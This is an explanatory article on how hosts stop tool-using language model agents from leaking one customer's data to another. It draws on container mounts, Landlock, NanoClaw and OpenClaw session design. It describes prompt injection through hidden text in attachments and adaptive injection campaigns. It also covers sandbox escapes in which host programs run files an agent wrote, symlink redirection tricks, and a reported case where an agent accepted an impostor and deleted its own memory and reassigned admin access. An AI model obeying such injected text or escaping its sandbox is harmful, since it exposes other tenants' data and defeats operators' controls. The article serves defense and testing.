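# Preventing cross-tenant data leakage by tool-using language model agents through isolation

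## What does it mean for an agent to leak one customer's data to another?

Cross-tenant data leakage is the disclosure of one customer's data to another customer of the same shared service. A tenant is any customer whose data the service must keep separate from everyone else's, whether a company, a department or a single user. Shared services have always had this problem because they keep many customers on the same machines and in the same database, which costs less than building a separate system for each. Language model agents make the problem harder because they help choose which data to fetch based on text, some of which strangers can write.

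*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a fixed set of arguments and, for example, reads a file, runs a shell command, queries a database or sends a message. The surrounding software, called the runtime, gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. The model produces a tool call, the runtime executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and produces the next call. All of this text is the model's context, where the operator's rules and the body of a stranger's email appear in the same form.

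Prompt injection exploits that mixture by placing text where the model will read it, to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In indirect injection, the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source, such as a web page, and does something that does not serve the user's task. In direct injection, an authorised user types a request that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's.

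Suppose a company hosts an agent for 40 firms. An employee of firm A asks the agent to summarise the morning's email. The agent opens an attachment in which someone has hidden instructions, in white text on a white page, to find other clients' contracts and send them to an outside address. Firm B's contract is on the same servers. Firm B has never dealt with the sender and cannot see what firm A's agent is doing, so its protection depends entirely on how the host built the service.

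Much of that protection usually comes from the operating system. Programs have to go through its core, the kernel, to reach files, memory or the network. On Linux, a kernel namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. Separate namespaces control which directories, running programs and network interfaces the processes see. A container combines several namespaces with other restrictions, so the processes inside it see a small private machine. They still share the host's kernel, which attackers can sometimes exploit. According to the documentation of NanoClaw, software that connects an agent to chat platforms, the agent sees exactly the files in its mounts, the host directories that the operator has made visible inside the container. If the operator mounts only firm A's folder, the agent has no path to the files in firm B's.

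### Three causes of a leak

In the hidden attachment case, an outsider with no account on the service steers firm A's agent and uses the agent's existing access. Firm A is also a victim, and the same attack may expose its own documents.

A malicious user at firm A with a valid login can ask the agent for firm B's contract without using any hidden text, or try different phrasings until one works. Training a model to distrust attachments does little against this, because the request comes from the person the agent is there to serve. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tests direct requests and prompt injection separately, which can reveal a service that handles one well and the other badly. The tests used three invented tenants with 100 documents each. They included 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents, and 90 prompt injection probes.

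Leaks also happen without an attacker, as when a programmer adds a new tool and forgets the line that restricts its query to the current customer. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that with *n* tools and *m* tables of customer data, there are on the order of *n* × *m* places to forget that line, and that the query then returns too many rows without raising an error. In a live example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), researchers requested a stored memory by its identifier, using the credential of an agent from a different group, and the service returned it. The code checked that the record belonged to the right customer but not to the right group. That leak stayed within one customer, but if the customer check had been missing instead, data would have crossed between customers.

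### How often does injection still work?

Designers of isolated systems tend to assume that, in the words of NanoClaw's documentation, "prompt injection eventually succeeds". In their threat model, Baig and colleagues give the attacker complete control over which tools the agent calls and with which arguments, and require the boundary between tenants to hold anyway. Designers then ask what firm A's agent could read once the attachment has fooled it, rather than whether the attachment will fool it. The answer stays valid when the host switches to another model.

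There is a serious case that this premise is becoming too pessimistic. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the preceding Opus 4.8. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that none of 140 valid multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The models resisted even when the researchers removed the protective wording from the prompts, and the researchers took this as a sign that the resistance comes from training. Simple measures also help weaker models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, reports that a short policy telling an agent to treat tool output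 as data and never as instructions cut the success rate of attacks on another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1% on one of two benchmarks. If results like these held against every attacker, a host might reasonably question whether it needs much isolation.

Models that resist a fixed injection can still fail against an attacker that adapts. Reflection's test plants one fixed message that poses as the user, and three models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) obeyed it in at most 0.2% of episodes. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models against sixteen AI agents in eight teams. The agents wrote candidate injections, saw how each one scored, shared notes and tried again, up to 320 times per scenario. Each of the three models withstood the attack in only 1 of 100 scenarios. Gemini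 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, withstood it in 66.

Resistance depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when attacked by three weaker Gemini models limited to 150 tries, but in 87% of scenarios when attacked by a copy of itself. Better models are therefore better at both defense and attack, and it is hard to see why the gain in defense should reliably outweigh the gain in attack.

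This was a harsh test, so its numbers should not be read as forecasts for firm A's inbox. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, and their attacker received a score after every try, which a stranger sending email does not. But a stranger can rehearse by renting the same model or a seat on the same 40-firm service. The attack goals were also harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, so they showed few signs of malice that a model could be trained to spot. A cross-tenant leak can be similarly hard to spot from inside the context, because the tool call that opens firm B's contract is an ordinary file read.

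Other tests fall between the fixed message and the swarm. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The competitors could see the conversation they were attacking, so the organisers treat the success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability rather than a real-world frequency. In *INFUSE* (2026), an indirect injection benchmark, 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise on average. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is closest to the attachment example because its attacks arrive inside documents.

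| Test | Attack | Success rate, most to least resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | One fixed message, no added policy | 0% to 45.4% of episodes |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Human competitors | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| *INFUSE* | Benchmark injections | 8.4% to 41.9% of runs |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Instructions inside documents | 10.7% to 89.7% of trials |
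| Kurakin and colleagues | Up to 320 adaptive tries | 34% to 99% of scenarios |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Some of the high figures come from old or small models, such as the 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The 10.7% is for Claude Sonnet 5, and injections aimed at extracting data worked on that model only 2% of the time.

Even low success rates add up over many attempts. VentureBeat, reporting Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, describes an attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the latter figure was 57.1%. *AgentCanary* (2026) likewise notes that moderate success rates accumulate as people use agents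 more. If the 40 firms together receive 1,000 attacks in a year that match the best rate from the public competition, 0.5% per attempt, the host should expect about five takeovers.

Resistance to injection therefore reduces how often attacks succeed, while isolation limits the damage when they do. Google DeepMind (2025) describes training its models against injection as making attacks harder and more resource-intensive, but concedes that no model is completely immune. With fewer successful attacks, the boundary between tenants has to hold less often, which is useful because boundaries have bugs too. Isolation also protects against malicious tenants and forgotten filters, where a model's ability to recognise hidden instructions is mostly irrelevant. But it does little to protect firm A itself. NanoClaw's documentation states that none of its containment layers can tell a sincere action from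 an injected one, and an agent under an attacker's control can read and destroy its whole workspace. Preventing that requires a model or detector that catches the injection, or a person who must approve the action.

### Borrowed authority

Computer security calls this kind of failure the confused deputy problem, after a compiler Norm Hardy described in 1988. The compiler had permission to write to a system's billing file because it needed to record usage. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Firm A's agent is in the same position if its database login covers all 40 firms, and Baig and colleagues call it a "stochastic deputy" because its choices also vary from run to run. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder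 argued in 1975 that every program should run with the least privilege its job requires, and following this principle limits the damage. An agent summarising firm A's email needs access only to that email. If it has no access to firm B's contract, an attacker who confuses it can't use it to reach the contract.

### Reachable data

Least privilege becomes something an operator can check once there is a list of everything the agent could read under an attacker's full control. That list is the agent's reachable data; some engineers call it the blast radius. For firm A's agent it is a union of four sets:

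*R* = *F* ∪ *M* ∪ *D* ∪ *S*

*F* holds the files mounted in the agent's container. *M* holds the messages and sessions visible to it, where a session is the stored history of one conversation. *D* holds the database rows its credentials can fetch, and *S* holds whatever shared components expose, such as a common cache or search index. Baig and colleagues give a formula for *D* alone. In their formula, when a tool accepts a customer's identifier as an argument, a controlled agent can reach the rows of every tenant its credential covers, regardless of which tenant the user was working for.

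For firm B to be safe, none of the four sets can contain any of its data. The agent can reach everything in their union, so strong isolation in one set does not make up for weak isolation in another. Firm B's contract probably exists in several places: the original PDF in a folder, a summary in the conversation history of firm B's own agent, the extracted text in a database table, and perhaps a fragment in a shared cache. Suppose all four paths initially reach the data of all 40 firms. The host then mounts only firm A's folder, gives firm A its own message queues and session store, and splits the cache by customer. Three of the sets now contain only firm A's data. But if the database login still covers all 40 firms, the agent can reach data from all of them, and the attacker can read the contract from the table instead of the folder. The three repairs protect anything that exists only as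 a file or a message, but they do not protect the text of firm B's contract.

A limit shortens this list only if the controlled agent cannot change it. An operator's instruction to read only firm A's documents does not shorten the list, because we assume the attacker now writes the agent's instructions. Nor does a check that runs with the agent's own privileges, because the agent could remove it. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent runtimes and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text.

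## How does limiting an agent's file access protect other users?

The files mounted in an agent's container, the set *F* in the formula above, are often the easiest part of its reachable data to reduce. Linux can give firm A's agent a view of the disk that doesn't include firm B's folder. The kernel maintains this view, so an agent that an attacker has taken over can't change it.

### A file tree without firm B

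Linux arranges files in a single tree of directories that starts at the root, written `/`. Mounting attaches a disk or a directory at some point in that tree. Each mount namespace has its own list of mounts, so processes in two namespaces can see two different trees.

A new namespace hides nothing by itself. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, it starts with a copy of the creating process's list of mounts. If the host keeps its customers' documents under `/srv/firms`, an agent started at this point could still open all 40 folders. The container software therefore does more work before it starts the agent, in roughly the order that the Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)* demonstrate:

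1. It marks the mounts in the new namespace as private. Most modern Linux systems share mounts between namespaces by default, so a disk that the host attached later could otherwise appear inside the container.
2. It prepares a small directory tree to serve as the new root, containing only the programs the agent needs.
3. It bind-mounts firm A's folder into the new tree, for example at `/workspace`. A bind mount makes an existing directory visible in a second place without copying it.
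4. It calls `pivot_root`, which makes the prepared tree the root and moves the old one into a subdirectory.
5. It unmounts the old tree, deletes the empty subdirectory and starts the agent.

When the agent now asks for `/srv/firms/firm-b/contract.pdf`, the kernel starts at the new root, finds no `srv` directory and returns an error. The contract is still on the same disk, but the agent has no path to it. An attacker can't get around this by rephrasing the request, because the protection doesn't depend on the agent following a rule about firm B.

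The agent must also be unable to undo these steps. Changing the root requires an administrative privilege, and NanoClaw, for example, starts every container with all such privileges removed. The kernel adds some protection when a less privileged namespace inherits mounts. The Linux man-pages give the example of an administrator who hides the system's password file by mounting an empty device over it. A process in the less privileged namespace cannot remove that mount or make an inherited read-only mount writable.

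### Path checks and Landlock

A simpler approach leaves the whole disk visible and puts a check in the tool that reads files. Before opening a file, the tool confirms that the path begins with `/srv/firms/firm-a/`. This takes a few lines of code and works on any operating system, but it is easy to get wrong. The path `/srv/firms/firm-a/../firm-b/contract.pdf` passes the check but leads to firm B's folder, because `..` means "go up a level". If the agent also has a shell, it can bypass the tool and read the file with an ordinary command. Even a careful check can fail, because another process can swap the file after the tool approves the path and before it opens the file. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, warns of such race conditions whenever ordinary programs try to enforce limits on resources that the kernel manages.

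Landlock moves the check into the kernel. A process lists the kinds of access to restrict, such as reading, writing and deleting, and then names the directories where it will still allow them. Once the process activates these rules, it can add restrictions but never remove them, and every process it starts inherits them. The process doesn't need administrator rights, so a runtime can use Landlock on machines where it isn't allowed to set up containers.

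Under Landlock, though, firm B's folder still has a path, and Landlock cannot yet restrict the call that reports a file's size and dates. An agent that guesses the name `/srv/firms/firm-b/merger-agreement.pdf` could therefore learn that the file exists and when it last changed, which may already be confidential. Landlock's file rules also don't apply to files that the process opened before it restricted itself. If the kernel lacks Landlock, Salaün's sample code runs without protection. That is reasonable for a desktop program meant to run everywhere, but a host with 40 customers should refuse to start the agent.

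Salaün argues in return that namespaces were not designed for access control, and that their complexity can itself cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them. They also give less precise control. A bind mount is either read-only or writable, whereas Landlock can let a process create files in a directory without letting it delete any. On a shared host, giving the agent no path to other users' files seems more valuable than this precision, and Landlock seems a good second layer. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to run different coding agents* (2026) describes this combination in OpenShell, a product that gives each agent its own container and applies Landlock rules inside it. If an operator mounts a directory by mistake, the Landlock rules can still block access to it.

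### What NanoClaw mounts

NanoClaw, which is open source and works with chat services such as Slack and Discord, organises its agents into agent groups. Each group has its own folder, memory and settings, and can hold many sessions. According to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, every active session runs in its own Docker container. The host starts the container when there is work to do and removes it afterwards. Data that must be kept is stored in host directories, which the host mounts again next time. To serve the 40 firms, an operator would create at least one agent group for each.

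The table combines the list of mounts that NanoClaw gave in July 2026 with the changes it had documented by October.

| What the host mounts | Agent's access | Which other sessions mount it |
|---|---|---|
| Session folder, with message databases and outgoing files | Read and write | None |
| Group workspace, with working files, memory and standing instructions | Read and write | All in the same group |
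| The model software's own state and settings | Read and write | All in the same group |
| Group configuration, assembled instructions and plugin code | Read only | All in the same group |
| The program that runs the agent, and shared skills | Read only | All in every group |
| Extra directories chosen by the operator | Read only unless the operator allows writing | Depends on the configuration |

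The program that runs the agent is one of the few things firm A's and firm B's containers share. If firm A's agent could write to it, an attacker could change the code that firm B's agent runs next, and the altered code would have access to firm B's files. Mounting the program read-only prevents this. Both agents can still read the program, but that exposes no customer data because the program contains none.

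The group's configuration file sits inside the writable workspace, so the host mounts the file a second time, as read-only, on top of the writable version. The agent can read its settings but cannot change them to give itself another mount. The host also keeps the authoritative copy in its own database and, according to NanoClaw's *Container configuration*, rewrites the file at every start.

The table does not include the host's home directory, its login keys, or the socket that programs use to control Docker. NanoClaw also keeps passwords and API keys outside the container, in a separate vault. This description comes from NanoClaw's own documentation, and an independent test could still find mistakes in the code.

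### The allowlist for extra mounts

Operators often need to mount something else, such as an archive of firm A's old contracts. Each addition enlarges *F*, so NanoClaw checks every request against an allowlist, a file that lists the host directories from which extra mounts may come. If the file doesn't exist or an edit has broken it, the host permits no extra mounts.

With a valid allowlist in place, the host makes five checks in order:

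1. The path inside the container must be relative and must not contain `..` or a colon, which could smuggle in other mount options.
2. The host follows any symbolic links, which are small files that point to another path, and finds the real directory. That directory must exist.
3. The real path must not match a blocked pattern. The built-in patterns cover login keys, cloud credentials and similar files, and an operator can add patterns but cannot remove these.
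4. The real path must lie under one of the allowed directories.
5. The mount is read-only unless both the request and the allowlist entry permit writing.

If a mount request fails, the host logs the reason and starts the container without that mount. The host follows links before checking for blocked patterns, because otherwise a link with a harmless name such as `notes` could lead to a folder of login keys.

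The allowlist is in the operator's home directory, outside NanoClaw's project folder, because agents can edit files in their workspaces. One of the built-in patterns also blocks the allowlist's directory, so nobody can mount it by mistake. Only a command on the host can add a mount to a group's configuration, so even an agent with permission to manage every group cannot add one from inside its container.

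None of the five checks compares the directory's owner with the group that will receive it. If the operator allows all of `/srv/firms`, a request to mount firm B's folder in firm A's container passes. The allowlist keeps agents away from the host's secrets, but the operator still has to match each firm with its folder. A multi-tenant service would be safer if it derived the path from the customer's account instead of letting someone type it.

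### What the limit is worth in documents

Suppose each of the 40 firms has 5,000 documents, or 200,000 in all, and the five successful takeovers a year estimated earlier are spread evenly across the firms. An attack exposes firm B's files whenever it takes over any agent that mounts them.

| File arrangement | Documents one agent can read | Documents of other firms | Takeovers a year that expose firm B's files |
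|---|---|---|---|
| One root shared by all firms | 200,000 | 195,000 | 5 |
| One workspace shared by three firms | 15,000 | 10,000 | 0.375 |
| One mount per firm | 5,000 | 0 | 0.125 |

If all the agents share a root directory, a successful attack on any firm exposes firm B's data. Giving firm B's agent its own mount limits the exposure to attacks that capture that agent, which happen once every eight years on average. If firm B shares a workspace with two other firms, the rate triples, because an attack that captures any of the three firms' agents exposes its data.

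These figures are illustrative and count only files. They also assume that the mounts work as intended, but mounts can fail in several common ways.

### Links, wide mounts and leftovers

An agent that creates a symbolic link to firm B's folder can't use it to reach the folder, because the kernel looks up the target in the container's own file tree, where the folder has no path. But if a program on the host follows the link, it looks up the target in the host's tree, where the folder exists.

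NanoClaw's host program, for example, writes incoming attachments into an `inbox` folder that the agent can modify. NanoClaw describes how a captured agent could replace that folder with a link, redirecting the host's write to anywhere the host can reach. A link can also redirect a read. If a host program collects outgoing attachments from a folder that firm A's agent controls, the agent could leave a link there to firm B's contract. A program that doesn't check for links would open it and deliver the contract to firm A.

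To prevent the redirected write, NanoClaw's host program first confirms that the folders are real directories. It then resolves the final path and blocks any write outside the session's folder. It also creates each file in a mode that fails if anything, including a link, already exists under that name. Programs should generally treat every name in an agent's folder as untrusted. Because an agent may swap a directory between the check and the write, the safest programs open the directory once and use that handle for every later operation.

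Some mounts expose too much without any trick. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Sandbox mechanics*, treat every mount as a grant of power and list some that give away more than people expect. Mounting a home directory exposes login keys and access tokens, so the slides suggest mounting an empty directory instead. Mounting Docker's control socket is worse, because a process that can send Docker commands can start a new container with access to the entire host disk. An early version of NanoClaw gave an administrative "main" group access to the project root, but the July 2026 list includes no such mount.

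Default settings can give an agent more access than the operator realizes. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, a bind mount is writable by default and includes anything mounted beneath the chosen directory. If an archive of all 40 firms' records is mounted inside firm A's folder, a bind mount of that folder includes the archive. On Linux kernels older than version 5.12, those inner mounts stay writable even when the outer one is read-only. The operator can exclude inner mounts and choose the narrowest directory the agent needs.

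Reused containers can also leak files between customers. Starting a container takes time, so a host may keep several running and assign them to whichever customer comes next. If firm B's agent extracts the text of a contract into a temporary folder and firm A's agent gets the same container afterwards, firm A's agent can read the text. Deleting the container removes the folder only if it was in the container's own disk layer. Docker notes that a volume, a storage area that Docker manages separately, outlives the container and that several containers can mount it at once. NVIDIA's *Workspace files* warns that destroying a sandbox does not delete the host files mounted in it. A host can avoid the problem by never passing a used container to another customer and by giving every persistent directory a single owner. NanoClaw deletes each container when it exits.

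### Programs that trust what an agent wrote

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published in July 2026, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security firm Pillar described a related weakness in the coding agents Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They found that in almost every case the agent did not have to break its sandbox, because a program outside the sandbox later ran or acted on a file that the agent had been allowed to write.

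In one case, an agent changed the copy of the Python interpreter stored in a project folder. The code editor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and executed that copy while checking which interpreters were available. In other cases, the agent changed a list of tasks that the editor would run automatically, or the settings of a version control tool. Developers have kept such files in project folders for years, assuming that a person wrote them.

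Cohen and colleagues group the faults into four patterns. Besides settings that work as code, they found sandboxes with incomplete lists of forbidden actions, lists of "safe" commands that ignored what a command's arguments could do, and privileged background programs, such as Docker, that the agent could give work to.

Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the vendors' responses suggest the problem is real. Of the seven weaknesses in the series, the vendors fixed five, and the researchers received a bounty for one of them. Google accepted the other two reports, both about Antigravity, as valid but lowered their priority because it considered the weaknesses difficult to exploit.

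The tests concerned developers' own computers, where an escape exposes one person's keys and code. The same pattern could do more damage on a shared host, which may run a search indexer, a virus scanner and a backup job that each need permission to read every customer's folder. If firm A's agent writes a file that makes the indexer run a command, that command can read firm B's contract. *F* would still nominally contain only firm A's documents, but the attacker could reach all 200,000.

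The researchers recommend running such helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. For the 40 firms, that means running a separate indexer process for each customer, with only that customer's folder mounted. They also advise requiring approval before an agent changes any file that can trigger execution, and recording whether a person or an agent wrote each file. NanoClaw similarly rebuilds a group's configuration from its own database, so the host never has to rely on the copy in the agent's workspace. Faults in the shared kernel need different remedies.

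### The group is the real boundary

All sessions in a NanoClaw agent group mount the same workspace and can write to it, so people in the group are less separated than their individual session containers may suggest. The agent can also use a built-in command to retrieve transcripts of the group's other sessions, but not those of other groups. NanoClaw therefore calls the agent group "the honest unit of blast radius". If an operator puts three firms in one group, a captured agent can read all 15,000 documents, even if each firm has its own chat and container.

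Write access to the workspace also puts other users at risk, because the workspace contains the group's memory and standing instructions, which the host supplies to later sessions. An attacker who takes control of firm A's agent can leave instructions there that steer firm C's agent the next day. Deleting firm A's container stops the compromised process but leaves those instructions in place.

NanoClaw offers four levels of isolation, listed here from strongest to weakest.

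| Level | What conversations share | Convenience given up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent groups | The host, plus read-only code, skills and base instructions | Files and memories don't carry over, and each group needs its own setup and credentials |
| One group, a session per thread | Files, memory, settings and credentials, with transcripts on request | A conversation doesn't continue automatically in another thread |
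| One group, a session per chat | The same | A conversation doesn't continue automatically in another chat |
| One group, a single session | Everything, including the conversation history | None |

A single session suits one person who starts a task on Slack and finishes it on Discord. Separate sessions for each chat or thread keep unrelated work out of the agent's context, but they are "not a confidentiality boundary", according to NanoClaw. Only separate groups protect people who must not see each other's files. A firm may need more than one group, for instance to keep personnel records away from an agent that answers strangers' emails.

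Separate groups are awkward when customers want to work together. Suppose three firms share a project with 300 documents. Rather than merge their groups, the operator can create a fourth that mounts only the project folder. If an attacker takes over that group's agent, it can read 300 documents instead of the 15,000 it could read if the groups were merged. However, somebody has to keep the folder up to date, and the project's agent cannot answer questions that require a firm's private files.

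## How does separating messages and sessions protect other users?

Even if firm A's agent cannot reach firm B's folder, it could find a summary of firm B's contract in a chat history, a reply waiting for delivery or the text of a scheduled task. These belong to *M*, the messages and sessions visible to the agent. To keep tenants' messages and sessions separate, a host gives each tenant a communication namespace, which is a set of message queues, directories or session records that only that tenant's agent can use.

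### Two meanings of "namespace"

A communication namespace is easy to confuse with two kernel namespaces that a container normally includes. The IPC (interprocess communication) namespace separates some of the channels through which programs on one machine exchange data, namely System V shared memory, semaphores and message queues, and POSIX message queues. If firm A's and firm B's agents both open a POSIX queue called `/jobs`, each gets its own. A network namespace gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, addresses, routing table and ports, so both agents can run a server on port 8080 without conflict.

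Neither covers ordinary files or Unix sockets with a path, which are connection points that programs find by file name. If the host mounts one directory in both containers, either agent can leave a file there for the other to read. Any process that can reach a socket's path and has permission can connect to it, even from a different network namespace. Docker's control socket is therefore dangerous inside a container even if the operator strictly limits the container's network. A network namespace also doesn't block traffic between containers. Docker's default network connects them through a virtual switch, so one container can reach another at its address unless the operator changes this.

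NanoClaw's *IPC system* describes the first version of NanoClaw, in which each agent group had its own directory of ordinary files. The developers called this directory an IPC namespace, but the kernel's IPC namespace had no effect on it because it held ordinary files. Firm A's agent couldn't open firm B's directory because the host mounted only firm A's directory in the agent's container. Other applications rely on program code alone, for instance by putting the tenant's name in front of every key in a shared database. That separation fails if any piece of code omits the name or uses the wrong one.

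### A message in NanoClaw's first design

Suppose an attacker has taken over firm A's agent and wants it to post in firm B's chat. In NanoClaw's first design, the attempt would go as follows:

1. The agent writes a small file into `/workspace/ipc/messages/`, giving the destination chat and the text to send.
2. The host program, which looks for new files every second by default, finds this one under `data/ipc/firm-a/messages/`. From that path, it concludes that firm A's group is the sender.
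3. The host looks up which group owns the destination chat and finds firm B's.
4. Because the two groups differ, the host blocks the message and logs a warning. Had the agent chosen firm A's own chat, the host would have sent the text.

The attacker could add a line to the file naming firm B as the source, but the host reads only the destination and the text. The host treats other requests the same way but gives wider rights to a "main" group, usually the administrator's private chat with the agent. The rules below come from *NanoClaw Security Model*.

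| Operation | Ordinary group | Main group |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to its own chat | Yes | Yes |
| Send a message to another group's chat | No | Yes |
| Schedule a task for itself | Yes | Yes |
| Schedule a task for another group | No | Yes |
| List scheduled tasks | Its own only | All |
| Manage other groups | No | Yes |

The rule on scheduling probably matters most. A scheduled task contains a prompt that the target group's agent will carry out later, with that group's files and credentials. If firm A's agent could schedule a task for firm B, the attacker could tell firm B's agent to send out the contract, and file mounts would not prevent it. Listing tasks can also leak information, since a task such as "every Monday, check whether the regulator has approved the merger" reveals the merger.

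The main group was the weak point because its agent could write to all 40 firms and schedule work for them. It had this access on the assumption that only the administrator talks to it. But an administrator may well ask the agent to read a web page or a customer's email, and hidden instructions in either could then reach every firm.

### Two databases for each session

By late April 2026, NanoClaw had replaced the message files with two SQLite databases for each session. SQLite keeps a whole database in one ordinary file, so the mounts still separate each session's data from the others'.

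NanoClaw's *Architecture* describes how a message moves through the new design. When an employee of firm A writes in a chat, the host looks up the chat, matches the sender to a user ID, checks whether that user may address the agent, and picks the session. It then writes the message into that session's `inbound.db` and wakes the container. A program in the container checks for new entries every second and passes them to the model. The model must put its reply in a block that names a destination, and any text outside such a block stays in the container. The program writes the reply into `outbound.db`. The host reads it, checks that the agent may write to that destination, and delivers it.

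According to NanoClaw's *Database schema*, each pair of databases is in a directory named after the group and the session. The host can therefore still identify who sent a message by the directory it was in, but every session now has its own queues.

NanoClaw uses two files because a SQLite database can become corrupted when programs on both sides of a container mount write to it. Normally only the host writes to `inbound.db` and only the container writes to `outbound.db`. The host writes to `outbound.db` only to answer forbidden commands without waking the container and to clean up after a container it has killed.

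This arrangement guards against crashes more than against attackers. The container mounts the whole session folder as writable, so an attacker who controls an agent with a shell could presumably alter `inbound.db` too. This would mostly affect the agent's own messages. But the file also holds a copy of the list of destinations the agent may use, so the host's check protects firm B only if it uses the central database, which only the host can open.

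### Why identity must come from the channel

In both designs, the host identifies the sender by something the sender cannot write. Captured agents and strangers typing into a chat control every word of their messages. If the host relied on that text to identify the sender, an attacker could impersonate someone just by writing "this is firm B's administrator".

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed what happens when a model has to judge who is speaking. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to chat apps, email, files and a shell. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own virtual machine. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

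One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no history there and accepted the impostor as its owner. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

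Separating the conversations helped the attacker here because Ash's suspicion in the first channel did not carry over to the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs itself. A host program that compares IDs before the model sees the message would have refused the attacker in both channels, regardless of what Ash remembered.

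### Session keys in OpenClaw

Once the host has identified the sender of a message, it must select which history to show the model. The host stores each conversation under a label called a session key. When a message arrives, it works out the key, loads the history stored under it and adds the new message. Two people whose messages produce the same key share a conversation, possibly without knowing it.

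By default, OpenClaw gives all direct messages the same session key, so they share one history. Suppose Alice at firm A and Bob at firm B both write to one agent. Alice asks it to assess a takeover offer, and Bob later asks what it has been working on. The model may give Bob the details of Alice's offer because they are in that history. This leak can happen without an attacker or an unusual tool call, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch it.

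The default makes sense for a personal assistant whose owner starts a conversation on a phone and continues it on a laptop. OpenClaw normally starts a new session at 4 a.m., which limits how much of Alice's history Bob can see. But for an agent that several people can message, OpenClaw's developers recommend changing the `dmScope` setting.

| `dmScope` | Which direct messages share a history |
|---|---|
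| `main` (default) | Everyone's, across all channels |
| `per-peer` | One sender's, across all channels |
| `per-channel-peer` (recommended) | One sender's on one channel |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | One sender's on one channel, through one account |

With the recommended setting, Bob's question produces a different key from Alice's, and the model receives only Bob's earlier messages. However, the setting also separates Alice's own conversations on Slack and Telegram. An operator can link her two accounts so that they share a session, but has to be sure that both are hers, because a wrong link would again combine two people's messages in one history.

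OpenClaw's developers call the setting "a messaging-context boundary, not a host-admin boundary". It determines which history the host loads automatically, but it does not give Alice and Bob separate machines, files or configurations. OpenClaw keeps the transcripts as files on the host, so if Bob's session has a shell outside any sandbox, a command run there could read Alice's transcripts. If users may attack each other, the developers advise running a separate gateway (the program that receives messages and manages sessions) for each group of people who trust one another.

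Operators can also run tools in a sandbox, but should check how many people share it. OpenClaw offers one container per session, one per agent, or a single container for all sandboxed sessions. With a single container, Alice and Bob can find each other's temporary files even if their histories are separate. For guests who log in through the gateway with their own profiles, OpenClaw also lets the operator make a sandbox compulsory for their role. Each guest then gets a separate environment and workspace whatever the general setting, and the session won't run if no sandbox is available.

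### Tools that open other sessions

Session keys also fail to keep users separate if the agent has a tool that can look up other users' sessions. OpenClaw's session tools let an agent list sessions, read their histories and send messages to them, which is useful when one agent hands part of a job to another. OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that these tools gave access to more sessions than some operators intended. When users who did not fully trust each other shared an agent, the tools could expose one user's transcripts to another.

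The weakness affected versions up to 2026.2.14 and scored 6.9 out of 10 for severity. The advisory describes it mainly as a configuration problem and rates the practical risk as low for the usual case of one agent and one trusted user. The old behaviour was dangerous for a host with 40 firms, which falls outside that case. The developers fixed the weakness by adding a visibility setting with four levels, which by default limits the tools to the current session and any sessions it has started.

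The problem also affects other agents and other versions of OpenClaw. In tests published in May 2026, Pirch and colleagues had one user try to extract another user's session data from OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. The attack worked on all four, even though IronClaw's developers had made security a main goal and NemoClaw runs the entire agent in a sandbox. One user could also change another's data on all but Nanobot. All four agents could also be prompted to message outsiders, which NanoClaw's check on destinations is meant to prevent.

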